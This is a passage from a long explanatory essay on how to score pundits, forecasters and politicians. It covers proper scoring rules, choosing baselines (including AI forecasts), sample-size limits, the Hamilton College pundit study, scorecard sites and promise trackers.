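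Dividing by the baseline's score again rewards forecasters for announcing probabilities they don't believe, which proper scores had prevented. If the baseline gives an event a 95% chance, it will score 0.0025 if the event happens and 0.9025 if it doesn't. Dividing by these scores makes the forecaster's squared error count 361 times as much if the event happens, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 50% gets the best expected score by announcing about 99.7%. Gneiting and Raftery cite Murphy's finding that the gain from such hedging fades as the number of independent forecasts grows. A scorecard can avoid the problem by subtracting the baseline's score instead of dividing by it, because the forecaster's announcement can't change that score. The commentator with the safe calls then matches the baseline, and the analyst beats the coin by 0.125.

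Subtraction also works for pundits who never give probabilities. If a prediction has baseline probability b, the scorer can award 1 − b points when it comes true and deduct b points when it doesn't. A pundit with no information beyond the baseline should end up around zero. One who gets only half of 20 predictions right still earns 4 points if each had a baseline probability of 30%. Luck alone would produce ten or more correct predictions only about one time in twenty.

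### Which baseline to use

The simplest baseline is a naive guess, such as 50%, the rule that nothing will change, or the historical frequency of similar events. This baseline can be very easy to beat. An election commentator will beat 50% by noticing which states always vote the same way.

Scorers can easily forget that a base rate has to come from earlier data. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) suggests that a useful forecast should score below its uncertainty term, meaning it has more resolution than miscalibration. But the uncertainty term is the score of someone who always announced the overall frequency, 70% in the example, which nobody knew until the ten events were over. A forecaster who said 60% each time would score 0.22, better than the coin but worse than this hindsight baseline. Meteorologists can take the frequency from decades of rainfall records, but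 scorers of punditry usually have no such records and are tempted to use the sample itself.

Prediction markets are much harder to beat. People trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 43 cents implies a probability of roughly 43%. Old prices stay on record with their dates, which makes markets useful for grading old remarks. But markets exist only for questions that enough people want to bet on, and their accuracy varies over time. A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that markets did no better than forecasts built from polls and similar indicators for most of the 2026 midterm campaign, but did better near Election Day, when those forecasts were out of date. A scorer must also use the price from the day the pundit spoke, since an October price reflects months of news that wasn't available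 to someone speaking in March.

Other forecasters who answered the same question at about the same time are also a fair baseline. They are hard to find for pundits, because pundits choose their own topics and two columnists seldom make the same checkable prediction in the same week.

### AI forecasts as a baseline

An LLM can answer almost any question a pundit raises, on the same day and for very little money, so it can provide a baseline where markets and rival pundits offer no forecast. How demanding that baseline is depends on how well the LLM forecasts, which has changed quickly.

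Metaculus regularly pits AI forecasting bots against a team of ten professional forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the latest round. If the two teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

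These points are differences in logarithmic scores, multiplied by 100. If a rival gave 50% to something that happens, a 20-point lead is like having given it 61%, and a 0.26-point lead is like having given it 50.1%. The professionals still have an edge as individuals, since four of the ten beat every individual bot.

The Forecasting Research Institute separately compares AI models with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 it published a post titled *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment, a company that grew out of Tetlock's tournaments and sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the top systems may be repackaging market prices. It cited a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market and its written rationale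 for one meeting included the phrase "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

Good Judgment has a commercial interest here, but the objection is reasonable if the question is whether AI can forecast independently. It matters less for a scorecard, which only needs a strong forecast to compare with the pundit's. Still, it means a scorer shouldn't treat the market and an AI that reads the market as independent benchmarks.

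The choice of AI matters a good deal. Wilson also tested a team of all 274 bots, and it lost to the professionals by 12.08 points. A scorer who wanted to flatter a pundit could pick a weak bot, so the scorecard should name the system in advance. Matching a strong AI baseline is impressive, since few people would expect a newspaper columnist to keep up with ten professional forecasters.

Computing an AI baseline after the event is risky for the same reason as having an LLM reword an old remark. A model released in 2026 may "forecast" a 2024 election by repeating the result from its training data. Telling the model to ignore the result doesn't reliably fix this. An older model with web search can still be exposed to the outcome, because websites update articles without changing the date and a search engine may rank articles that proved right above ones that proved wrong. Any such leak makes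 the baseline look better than a forecast made before the event would have been, which makes the pundit look worse by comparison.

People have the same problem, since an analyst who knows that a government fell can easily find a set of "similar" governments that mostly fell. The safest course is to run the baseline on the day of the pundit's remark and store the answer with its date. For old remarks, archived market prices and forecasts published at the time are better evidence than anything a scorer can generate now.

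### How many predictions it takes

Suppose a pundit makes 18 predictions, each with an even chance of coming true, and gets 13 (72%) right. Someone flipping coins would get 13 or more right, or 5 or fewer, about 10% of the time. To differ from chance at the usual two-sided 5% level, the pundit needs 14 right, since coin flips would give 14 or more right, or 4 or fewer, only about 3% of the time.

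A small sample also hides real ability. A pundit whose true hit rate is 60% has only a 9% chance of getting 14 or more predictions right out of 18. The scorer needs about 200 predictions to have an 80% chance of telling such a pundit apart from a coin. Comparing probability forecasts can take even more. If every event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% will beat one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 in Brier score. Showing that this difference isn't luck takes about 660 questions.

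When a scorecard covers many people, some of them can also score well by luck. If 100 pundits each guess on 18 even-chance predictions, one or two will probably get at least 14 right, and a site that shows the top of the table on its front page will feature them.

All these figures assume that the predictions are independent, an assumption that can fail badly for elections. In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) asked how long a skilled forecaster would need to build a better record than a pundit who flips a coin. FiveThirtyEight, a well-known forecasting site, had called three of the previous four presidential elections correctly. A forecaster with a true hit rate of 75% has only a 37.5% chance of being ahead of the coin-flipper after one election. That chance takes 24 elections, or 96 years,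 to reach 95%, and for a forecaster who is right 55% of the time it takes 2,236 years.

It might seem that the 50 states and the District of Columbia would supply 51 tests per election instead of one. They don't, because when the polls are wrong in Wisconsin they are usually wrong in Michigan too. Grimmer and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case. Let σ² be the variance of a single right-or-wrong result, N the number of states, T the number of elections, and ρ the correlation between the forecaster's results in any two states in the same year. Then the variance of the measured accuracy is

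σ²(1 − ρ)/(NT) + σ²ρ/T

Adding states shrinks the left-hand term but not σ²ρ/T, which only more elections can reduce. With a correlation of 0.2 (an invented figure), 50 states provide less information than five independent ones, and so would any larger number of states.

Grimmer and colleagues also ran a simulation in which FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model was exactly true, and measured how long its record would take to stand out from that of The Economist's model. It took 21 elections, or 84 years, using Brier scores for each state, and more than 4,000 years using errors in the predicted number of electoral votes. The two models were similar, so nobody would lose much by picking the wrong one, and presidential elections are about the worst case for scoring forecasters. A commentator who makes 50 predictions a year about unrelated subjects gives a scorer far more evidence.

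But pundits' predictions are often related. Somebody convinced that inflation will stay high may predict rising interest rates, falling house prices, a weak stock market and a defeat for the government. If inflation falls, most of these predictions may fail together, and a scorer who counts each miss as independent overstates the evidence. The scorer can group predictions that depend on the same view and calculate the margin of error from the number of groups.

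### The 2026 Senate races

One careful comparison from the American midterm elections of November 2026 still proves little. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared its superforecasters' probabilities for 16 races with the prices on Polymarket, a prediction market, on the day before the vote. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.086 and Polymarket's was 0.101.

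Those figures assumed that the Democrat Mary Peltola would win in Alaska, which was still counting votes. The Associated Press called the race for her on 17 November (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*), so the scores are unchanged. She received 50.2% of first choices in the complete count (Huang, 2026, *Results in Alaska's 2026 ranked choice voting elections*). If the Republican had held the seat, Good Judgment's lead would have been wider, at 0.108 to 0.130.

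The comparison has several strengths. Both sides answered the same questions on the same day, the scoring rule is proper, and the baseline is strong. The choice of day didn't obviously favour Good Judgment either, since the New York Times analysis found that markets were most accurate near the election. But an average lead of 0.015 across 16 races adds up to about 0.24 in squared error, and all of it comes from five races.

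| Race | Superforecasters | Polymarket | Superforecasters' gain in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 52% | 43% | 0.095 |
| South Carolina | 30% | 26% | 0.058 |
| Ohio | 85% | 74% | 0.045 |
| Michigan | 84% | 75% | 0.037 |
| Kansas | 55% | 53% | 0.018 |

The percentages are the Democrats' chances, and Democrats won all five races. On the other eleven races combined, the two sets of forecasts scored about the same. If Democrats had lost only Iowa, the lead over Polymarket would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. If they had lost all five, Polymarket would have won by about 0.03.

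Democrats had a very good night, and the superforecasters had been more optimistic about them than Polymarket in these five states. That optimism could reflect better judgement or a lean that happened to match the national swing, and one election isn't enough to tell which. With the same invented correlation of 0.2, 16 races give as much information as four independent ones.

The scoring date also matters. A week before the vote, the superforecasters gave the Democrat in Kansas 52% and Polymarket gave him 38%. Scoring the forecasts on that day would have raised Kansas's contribution to the superforecasters' lead from 0.018 to 0.154.

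Rankings based on a single outcome are weaker still. Morris (2026), in *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election*, notes that his own model gave Democrats a 98% chance of winning the House, ahead of Nate Silver's 96%, Polymarket's 94.5% and several others, the lowest at 84%. Since the Democrats won, this ranking lists the forecasters by how sure they were of a Democratic victory. If the Democrats had lost, the order would have been reversed. Morris and Good Judgment were also grading themselves. This matters even if neither cheated, because a forecaster who had done badly would have been less likely to publish the comparison.

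### Passing a calibration test without knowing anything

Many proposed scorecards centre on a calibration chart, but a forecaster can easily look good on one. A commentator could take seven statements that are certain to come true and three that are certain to fail, and give each a 70% probability. Their calibration would be perfect, but their Brier score would be 0.21, which is very poor for ten questions whose answers everybody knew.

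That trick depends on choosing the questions. But Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the subject and has to answer every question can still become as well calibrated as they like in the long run. This is true even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's method picks the outcomes to spoil their calibration.

The forecaster needs to randomise. Otherwise the opponent can make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and not happen whenever it is 50% or above, and every forecast will be badly off. Randomising prevents this because the opponent can't know in advance which number the forecaster will give.

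A simpler method that Foster published later shows how it works. The forecaster allows only certain values, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%, and records how often events happened after each one. If some value's record is about right so far, they announce that value. If none is, they look for two neighbouring values, such as 40% and 50%, where events have happened too often after the lower one and too rarely after the higher one. Such a pair must exist, because 0% can never have been too high and 100% can never have been too low, so the error must change direction somewhere between them. The forecaster then picks one of the two at random, with odds that depend on the size of the two errors. If the event happens, this tends to correct the higher value's record, and if it doesn't, the lower one's. In the long run, the spacing between the values limits the remaining error. The forecaster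 needs no knowledge of politics, the weather or anything else except their own past record.

This is a small threat in practice, because it takes a long run of forecasts and pundits are unlikely to bother. It matters for the design of scorecards because it means that good calibration alone isn't evidence of knowledge, however long the record.

Comparing a forecaster with a better-informed one on the same questions avoids the problem. Suppose an event happens every other day. Someone who says 50% each day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. A rival who has noticed the pattern, and says 90% on days when the event happens and 10% on the others, is slightly underconfident but gets a better score of 0.01. After ten days, the rival has given the actual sequence of outcomes a probability about 357 times as high as the first forecaster did. The logarithm of that ratio is the difference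 between their total logarithmic scores. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proved in *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008) that a test of this kind can identify which of two experts is informed, unless their forecasts are so close that the choice hardly matters.

The test works only if one of the two forecasters is informed, which is another reason to use a market or a strong AI system as the baseline rather than a coin. The forecasters also have to answer without seeing each other's numbers, or the uninformed one can copy. A pundit being scored can usually look up the market price before speaking. A pundit who repeats that price every time will have an excellent calibration chart if the market is well calibrated, but will score exactly zero once the scorer subtracts the market's score.

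## What scorecards of commentators have found

Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, the best-known study of expert predictions, graded experts' answers to questions he had set, not what pundits said in public. Over about twenty years, he asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to give probabilities for future events. *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?*, by Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues, puts the total at 82,361 predictions. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as no change, more of something or less of it, and the experts gave each a probability, so they answered roughly a third as many questions.

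The average expert was barely more accurate than someone with no knowledge who assigned a one-third probability to each of three possible outcomes. Simple extrapolation from past data typically did better than the experts, who also predicted too much change. Those with extreme views did worse than moderates.

The experts who forecast well differed from the rest mainly in how they thought. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who know one big thing, and foxes, who know many things. Hedgehogs apply one theory everywhere, are very confident, and dismiss evidence against that theory. Foxes combine evidence from many sources, doubt big theories, and accept criticism more easily. Foxes forecast better in virtually every field, over short and long periods, and at every level of expertise.

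Education and popularity made experts more confident but no more accurate. Tetlock and Gardner go further in *Superforecasting*, reporting that the more famous experts were less accurate. Broadcasters may be part of the reason, since experts who tell one bold story ("hedgehogs") make livelier guests than those who qualify their claims ("foxes").

These people answered set questions anonymously, while pundits choose their subjects and speak under their own names. It isn't clear which way this difference biases the results. Pundits can raise their hit rate by sticking to easy subjects, but entertaining an audience or cheering for a party would lower it. Finding out requires grading what pundits say on air and in print.

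### The Hamilton College study

Donaldson and four other students at Hamilton College, in New York State, scored commentators' predictions for the 2008 American election. They listed 22 widely read columnists and 36 people who had appeared at least five times on the Sunday political talk shows. They drew 25 names at random and added the columnist George Will because he was so prominent. For most people, they read 20 randomly chosen columns or transcripts of up to 20 television appearances from September 2007 to December 2008. They recorded 472 predictions.

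To identify predictions, they compiled a dictionary of predictive words and gave each a number from 1 (the event won't happen) to 5 (it definitely will), with 3 for a hedge. Two students coded each person's predictions separately and then agreed on a final list. They dropped predictions whose condition was never met, including several by Bob Herbert of the New York Times, who had described the policies that both a President Clinton and a President Obama would pursue.

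Each person gained one point for each prediction that leaned the right way and lost one for each that leaned the wrong way, whether they said "probably" or "definitely". Hedges scored zero. The students divided the total by the number of predictions and multiplied by ten, so scores ran from −10 to 10.

They then compared each person's accuracy with that of a coin flip. Six people did significantly better, four did significantly worse, and the other sixteen showed no significant difference.

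| Person | Right | Wrong | Hedged | Score | Right, leaving out hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Krugman, columnist | 15 | 1 | 1 | 8.2 | 94% |
| Maureen Dowd, columnist | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7.3 | 90% |
| Ed Rendell, Democratic governor | 15 | 1 | 4 | 7.0 | 94% |
| Chuck Schumer, Democratic senator | 11 | 2 | 0 | 6.9 | 85% |
| Nancy Pelosi, Democratic Speaker of the House | 20 | 3 | 4 | 6.3 | 87% |
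| Hank Paulson, Treasury secretary | 16 | 4 | 2 | 5.5 | 80% |
| George Will, columnist | 18 | 14 | 16 | 0.8 | 56% |
| Sam Donaldson, ABC commentator | 7 | 9 | 9 | −0.8 | 44% |
| Lindsey Graham, Republican senator | 13 | 27 | 1 | −3.4 | 33% |
| Cal Thomas, columnist | 1 | 14 | 0 | −8.7 | 7% |

(The study's abstract names the columnist Kathleen Parker among the six instead of Paulson. This must be a slip, because she made only six predictions and got four right, which a coin does quite often.)

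George Will was right more often than wrong, but he is among the four who did worse than a coin because the test counted his 16 hedges as failures. A coin flip has no outcome equivalent to a hedge. The students also used the probability of getting exactly the observed number right, while the usual test uses the probability of a result at least that extreme. They thought their version was more conservative, but it produces smaller p-values, so it makes more people's results look significant.

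Leaving out the hedges and applying the usual two-sided test changes the count to seven better than a coin, two worse and seventeen indistinguishable. The columnist David Brooks joins those who did better, while Will and Sam Donaldson are no longer among those who did worse, leaving only Graham and Thomas.

How hedges are counted also affects the study's conclusion that pundits as a whole are no better than a coin flip. The results for the 26 individuals add up to 436 predictions, slightly fewer than the 472 recorded. Of these 436, 229 were right, 130 were wrong and 77 were hedged. That is 53% right if hedges count as failures, or 64% if they are excluded.

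The students also supported the coin-flip conclusion by noting that people with more predictions tended to have scores closer to zero. They inferred that the good scores would probably fall as more data came in. But a longer record reduces the effect of luck, which moves a score toward the person's actual ability, and that needn't be zero. Only four people had 25 or more predictions, and one of them, Pelosi, scored 6.3.

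### How much the hit rates mean

A 64% hit rate isn't very impressive, though, because many of the predictions were easy, and a coin flip was too weak a baseline for them. Dowd got credit for predicting that large numbers of American troops would stay in Iraq for years, and Paulson for predicting, in the middle of a financial crisis, "We will work through this". Brooks made seven correct predictions in a single column about financial regulation, including that the government would put some oversight in place. Donaldson and colleagues acknowledge that many of the successes were obvious calls.

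Many predictions were also nearly identical. Graham, a friend and adviser of the Republican candidate John McCain, repeatedly predicted in different words that McCain would win certain swing states and the presidency. These predictions account for many of his 27 misses and could almost be counted as one. Many of Paulson's predictions also differed only in wording.

Krugman's record has the same weakness. According to a comment in the forum discussion *I am considerably more skeptical of op-eds and other punditry*, about half of his predictions were, in effect, that the financial crisis would be very bad. He deserves credit for saying so, and he apparently did well on his political predictions too. But if eight of his 15 successes count as one, he has only eight independent successes.

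### Why liberals came out ahead

The students asked Hamilton's government faculty and students to rate each person from 1 (most conservative) to 9 (most liberal), and then looked for traits associated with accuracy. Liberals were more accurate, and on an error scale from 0 to 4, the model's estimate for the most liberal person was nearly two points better than for the most conservative.

The most likely explanation is that Democrats won. The politicians in the sample, and some of the columnists, mostly predicted victory for their own side. The students wrote that Rendell did well because of "his partisan identification and his party's ultimate victories", and Graham did badly because his party lost. If McCain had won, their scores might well have been reversed. Techdirt's *Can Pundits Actually Prognosticate?* (2011) asked whether the same exercise before a Republican victory would have produced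 the opposite result.

To address this, Donaldson and colleagues reran the analysis without predictions about the November election, and liberals still came out ahead. That helps, but it doesn't rule out the effects of other unusual events in those 16 months. The economy collapsed under a Republican president, which favoured anyone who had been gloomy about his policies. Thomas, who scored 1.5 on the ideology scale, kept warning of a terrorist attack that didn't come. The students were reluctant to generalise beyond the period and suggested repeating the study over several elections.

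The sample is also small for this purpose, because there are only 26 people to compare, however many predictions they made. Two outliers, Krugman and Thomas, are near opposite ends of the scale. There are plenty of exceptions too. Brooks and Paulson were in the conservative half of the scale and did well, while the Democratic senator Carl Levin got three predictions right and four wrong.

The study also found that people with law degrees predicted worse. This result is much more doubtful, because the students tested 30 variables at once, and one or two would usually look significant at the 5% level by chance. They attributed the result to lawyers learning to argue one side, like Tetlock's hedgehogs, but they hadn't measured anyone's style of thinking.

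### Professionals who predict well

Election handicappers, who rate each congressional race as safe for a party, leaning towards it or a toss-up, have a much better record. Grossmann (2026), in *How well can we predict elections?*, interviewed the political scientist Michael Franz about a study of these ratings back to the 1960s. Franz and his co-author compared the last rating before each election with the result. The ratings came mostly from the Washington publication Congressional Quarterly for the first four decades, and from its successors for later elections.

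The handicappers rarely picked the wrong winner, and their ratings often indicated how close the race would be. They usually agreed with one another and largely matched more complicated statistical models. They were about as good in the 1960s, without modern tools, as they are now.

The handicappers did well partly because, as Franz points out, most congressional races aren't competitive and are easy to call safe. The toss-up category also lets them avoid picking a winner in the hardest races. But they did well too on races they rated as leaning one way, where the outcome is less certain.

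The timing helped the handicappers, since Franz used their ratings from just before the vote, when polls are most informative. Timing can't be the whole explanation, because Graham still predicted a McCain victory two days before the 2008 election, despite clear polling. His role was to help McCain, whereas a handicapper has little to offer except accuracy. Handicappers also answer the same kind of question every two years and soon learn the result, much like weather forecasters.

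Expert raters can still miss a big swing. Morris graded forecasts of the 2026 midterms and found that expert raters had lagged behind his own model in forecasting the scale of the Democratic victory. However, he was judging his competitors, and his finding covers only one election.

### Scorecards that came and went

The Hamilton students believed they were the first to grade people on predictions made purely in the media, but a commenter on Crooked Timber's *Scoring the pundits* (2011) noted that the political scientist Lee Sigelman had done something similar in the mid-1990s for the regulars of *The McLaughlin Group*, a political debate show on television. Slate published a pundit scorecard for the 2012 election, which Taylor shared in *Pundarts!*. Each of these covered one programme or one election, so none could track anyone's record over time.

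PunditTracker, the site Sanjay Ayer co-founded, was meant to be permanent. In October 2013 it checked the World Series picks of 63 sports pundits and found that none had picked either of the baseball teams that got there, according to Marketplace's *Sports pundits not exactly Nate Silver when it come to World Series* (2013).

This mostly shows that sports pundits think alike, not that they are useless. Each league had 15 teams, so if the 63 had picked at random, about eight would have named at least one of the finalists. Since none did, they must have picked the same few favourites, which makes their 63 failures closer to two or three independent ones.

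It is unclear when or why PunditTracker stopped. The amount of work is a plausible reason, given that Arb needed about eight person-weeks to grade three science-fiction writers by hand. Lack of interest is another, if Hanson's story about the abandoned media project is true. LLMs have greatly reduced the work of grading, but they don't make readers more interested in the results.

### MissedTakes

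The most ambitious scorecard running in 2026 is MissedTakes, which Ben Garves's firm, The GoodApps Company, builds and pays for. It grades pundits on American elections and on the NFL, the main American football league. All of its figures are self-reported. By 15 October, it had gone through 10,079 articles and episodes and graded 12,767 predictions (MissedTakes, 2026).

Its design avoids several of the Hamilton study's problems. It scores each prediction from 0 to 100 and ranks pundits by how far their scores beat that of a naive guess on the same question, such as that the favourite will win or that last season's results will repeat. It also tracks how early in the season pundits make their predictions and what share of their claims are specific enough to check, so a vague claim such as "could be a sneaky playoff team" counts against them.

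MissedTakes' *How Accurate Are NFL Experts' Predictions?* reports an average score of 61.9 across 11,180 NFL predictions. The pundits' advantage over the naive guess varies a lot with the type of question:

| Type of prediction | Number graded | Pundits | Naive guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes a team's roster | 1,605 | 89.6 | 79 |
| Where players go in the annual draft | 2,919 | 66.0 | 50 |
| Who wins a game | 1,969 | 58.0 | 57 |
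| How many games a team wins in a season | 284 | 49.1 | 45 |
| Who wins the Super Bowl | 137 | 34.3 | 9 |
| Who gets Pro Bowl or All-Pro honours | 65 | 0.0 | 78 |

Most fans would want a football pundit to pick the winners of games, and the experts are one point better at this than somebody who always picks the favourite. They do much better on rosters and the draft, where reporters may simply have heard what teams intend to do.

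The bottom row looks like a mistake. An average of exactly zero would require all 65 predictions to have failed completely, on questions where a naive guess scores 78, and a grading error seems much more likely.

MissedTakes's headline comparison has the average prediction scoring 17.6 points above the naive guess, but the average gap across prediction types, weighted by the number graded, is only about 10. The site's ranking score must be on a different scale, because one pundit's weekly average was 183.5, and two scores out of 100 can't differ by more than 100.

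Shortly before the November midterms, the site reported a mean accuracy of 69.3% across about 1,600 election predictions. That number is hard to interpret without the accuracy of the naive guess for comparison, because it depends on how many of the predictions were about safe seats.

Counting predictions also overstates the amount of evidence. MissedTakes defines a "take" as one published prediction that it has summarised, quoted and logged, whether or not graded. In mid-October it had 7,878 takes but 12,767 graded predictions, so a single remark often produces more than one grade.

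### AI Forecast Ledger

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a much smaller project that grades well-known predictions about AI. In August 2026 it listed twelve predictions and had settled five, one as a hit and four as misses. The hit was the prediction that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses were Amodei's forecast about code, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's about radiologists.

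A success rate of 20% on five predictions is very little evidence of how accurate AI forecasters are, especially as the site picks "the loudest public predictions", which tend to be extreme. The one correct prediction came from a bet that Eliezer Yudkowsky made with Paul Christiano, and people can accept a bet at good odds without thinking the event likely.

The site publishes its rule and evidence for each grade, so readers can dispute them. Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The site counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. But Hinton's forecast, as quoted, was about how well the software would perform, and a hospital can go on hiring radiologists for years after software beats them at reading scans. "Missed" may still be the right grade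 for 2021, but the number of radiologists isn't enough to show that. Two LLMs checked the verdict and agreed with it, but their agreement doesn't support the verdict if the rule is wrong.

### How many people can be ranked

Some pundits predict better than others. Krugman was right on 15 of the 16 predictions he committed to and Thomas on one of 15, a gap that is very hard to attribute to luck, even after allowing for repetition and a favourable year. Tetlock's foxes and hedgehogs differed in accuracy across many subjects and two decades.

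Ranking everybody in between is harder. Distinguishing a pundit with a 60% hit rate from a coin flip takes about 200 independent predictions, and the longest record in the Hamilton study, Will's, had 48. On MissedTakes, only 49 of 851 NFL pundits had ten or more graded articles in early October, and one of the top ten in its ranking had more than 200 graded predictions. Five days later, the new leader in MissedTakes' *Most Accurate NFL Analysts, Ranked by Record* had 14 graded predictions, which the site labelled a "limited sample".

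Pundits who answer identical questions are easier to compare, because the questions they all get wrong cancel out. *Who is the Best at Predicting Oscar Winners?* compiled 970 predictions by eight Oscar pundits, and the leader got seven more right than one of his rivals out of more than 100. That gap comes entirely from the categories where the two disagreed. If there were 25 of those, for example, the leader would have been right in 16 and the rival in 9, and luck alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time.

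Even the longest records may not show which of two commentators predicts better. The sports host Rich Eisen got all six of his graded predictions right in one week of October, but his accuracy over 466 predictions was 61%. Colin Cowherd, another host, got 55% of 415 right. The difference would be borderline statistically significant if all those predictions were independent. They aren't, because most are about how a whole season will turn out, so misjudging one team in August can produce several misses.

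## Scoring politicians and officials

Politicians can influence some of the outcomes they predict. Unlike a sports host forecasting a team's season, a finance minister who predicts lower borrowing can cut spending to achieve it. Politicians also speak to persuade, as Lindsey Graham did in the Hamilton sample when he kept predicting a McCain victory. Many of their forecasts are conditional, usually on whether somebody adopts a policy.

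### Forecasts with an "if" in them

Suppose a water minister says in May that if the government doesn't ban garden hoses, there is a 90% chance that the reservoirs will be less than a fifth full by September. The government bans hoses, and in September the reservoirs are half full. The forecast applied only if there was no ban, so it is void, and a scorer should neither reward nor penalise it.

A careless scorer might have dropped the condition and recorded the minister's forecast as "reservoirs less than a fifth full by September". The minister would then get a Brier score of 0.81, but would have scored 0.01 if the government had ignored the warning and the reservoirs had run low. Scoring forecasts this way punishes officials for giving warnings that people act on.

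A prediction scored as void may still have been wrong. The summer may have been so wet that the reservoirs would have stayed half full without the ban. If scorers gave credit for prevented disasters, any alarmist could claim it. A neighbouring region with similar rainfall and no ban would provide some evidence, but often there is no such region.

Politicians can also avoid being graded by making conditional predictions. If a bill has no chance of passing, an opposition politician can safely predict that it would ruin the economy. A scorecard should therefore show how many of a person's forecasts were void because their conditions were never met, next to the ones it graded.

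Even when a forecast's condition is met, its causal claim is hard to check. A minister who says "If this bill passes, wages will rise" presumably means they will rise more than they would have without the bill, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

A common substitute is an old forecast. In a report from the White House (2026), President Trump credits his 2017 tax law with a $4,992 increase in average real wages and an extra 2.5% of economic growth, both compared with estimates by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes forecasts for Congress. This comparison credits the law with everything that made the economy do better than CBO expected. In the economic assumptions for its 2027 budget, the White House (2026) reports that CBO's two-year forecasts of annual growth have missed by an average of 0.8 percentage points since 2002. So after two years, the economy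 is typically about 1.6% larger or smaller than CBO forecast, whether or not Congress has passed a big tax law.

### How promise trackers grade pledges

Promises are easier to settle than claims about a policy's effects, since a tracker only has to establish what happened. PolitiFact has tracked presidents' campaign promises since 2009, according to the National Press Club Journalism Institute's *How PolitiFact uses the MAGA-Meter to monitor presidential campaign promises* (2025). PolitiFact followed 102 promises from Trump's first campaign and is following 75 from his 2024 campaign. Its reporters research each promise and rate it as kept, broken, a compromise, stalled, in the works or not yet rated. According to PolitiFact's *MAGA-Meter* page, the ratings depend on verifiable outcomes, not the president's intentions or effort.

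Under this rule, reporters don't have to guess at motives, but a president whom Congress blocks can get the same rating as one who never tried. *Promises Made, Promises Kept?* (Thomson and Schneider, 2026) gives the example of a British prime minister who vowed to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands". European Union rules on free movement, employers' demand for migrant workers and global shocks kept the numbers high. "Broken" still seems the right grade, because the promise was about a number and the free-movement rules were already known. Voters can use the grade to judge how far to rely on such pledges, but not how hard the government tried.

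The summary figure also depends on how the tracker counts unfinished promises. In January 2026 Trump told an audience in Detroit, "I've kept all my promises, and much more". PBS reported that nearly a third of the 75 had stalled. AllMind AI's *Trump says he's kept all of his campaign promises*, a machine-written summary of the same article, lists about 19% as kept and 45% as in the works, with three compromises and one broken promise (to end the war in Ukraine within 24 hours). The 14 kept promises make up 19% of the full list but 78% of the 18 that PolitiFact had rated as kept, broken or a compromise. With three years of the term left, neither figure is much of a guide to the final result.

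### How often parties keep their promises

PolitiFact chooses which promises to track. Political scientists avoid this selection problem by going through whole party manifestos. In *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017) compiled over 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries: the United States, Canada, Bulgaria and nine in Western Europe. They counted a statement as a pledge only if it was specific enough to check, and graded each pledge as fully, partly or not fulfilled by the end of the government's term. A party that promised to cut a tax rate from 25% to 20% but cut it only to 23% had partly fulfilled its pledge.

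Nine researchers on the project tested how well they agreed with one another by independently reading parts of a Canadian manifesto. Two coders typically agreed on about 74% of the statements that either had marked as a pledge. In a test of judging whether pledges had been fulfilled, pairs of coders agreed 93% of the time. As with podcasts, deciding what counts as a promise was harder than deciding how it turned out.

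Parties that entered government fulfilled 61% of their pledges at least partly. The rate was 86% for British parties governing alone and 57% for Dutch parties in coalitions. In the United States, the president's party fulfilled a little over 60%, about the same as some coalition parties elsewhere.

Sharing the cabinet with another party seems to hinder a party from keeping its pledges more than lacking a majority in parliament does. In a 2016 version of the study, Thomson and colleagues found that parties that governed alone kept their pledges at the highest rates, with or without a legislative majority. They had expected the majority to matter less, partly because earlier research on the United States had found that divided governments could pass as much important legislation as unified ones. Within coalitions, a party was more likely to keep a pledge if it held the prime minister's post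 or if a partner had made a similar pledge. The ideological distance between the partners made no clear difference.

These differences mean that a scorecard shouldn't compare a German minister's record directly with a British one's. The average for similar governments is a better baseline. Another is the share of losing parties' pledges that are fulfilled anyway, which may happen because the winners promised the same thing or because any government would have done it. Thomson and colleagues found that this share is substantially lower than the share for winning parties, so winning office helps a party get its promises carried out.

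Voters have a much lower opinion of politicians' promises. In 31 of the 33 countries in an international survey, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their election promises. Yet Thomson and colleagues report that people can often tell whether a specific promise was kept.

Voters aren't necessarily irrational, because the 61% includes partly fulfilled pledges and gives a minor administrative reform the same weight as a promise to end a war. Someone who voted for a party because of one big promise that it then broke won't be consoled by forty small ones it kept. But the belief that politicians don't even try to keep their promises is hard to reconcile with the data.

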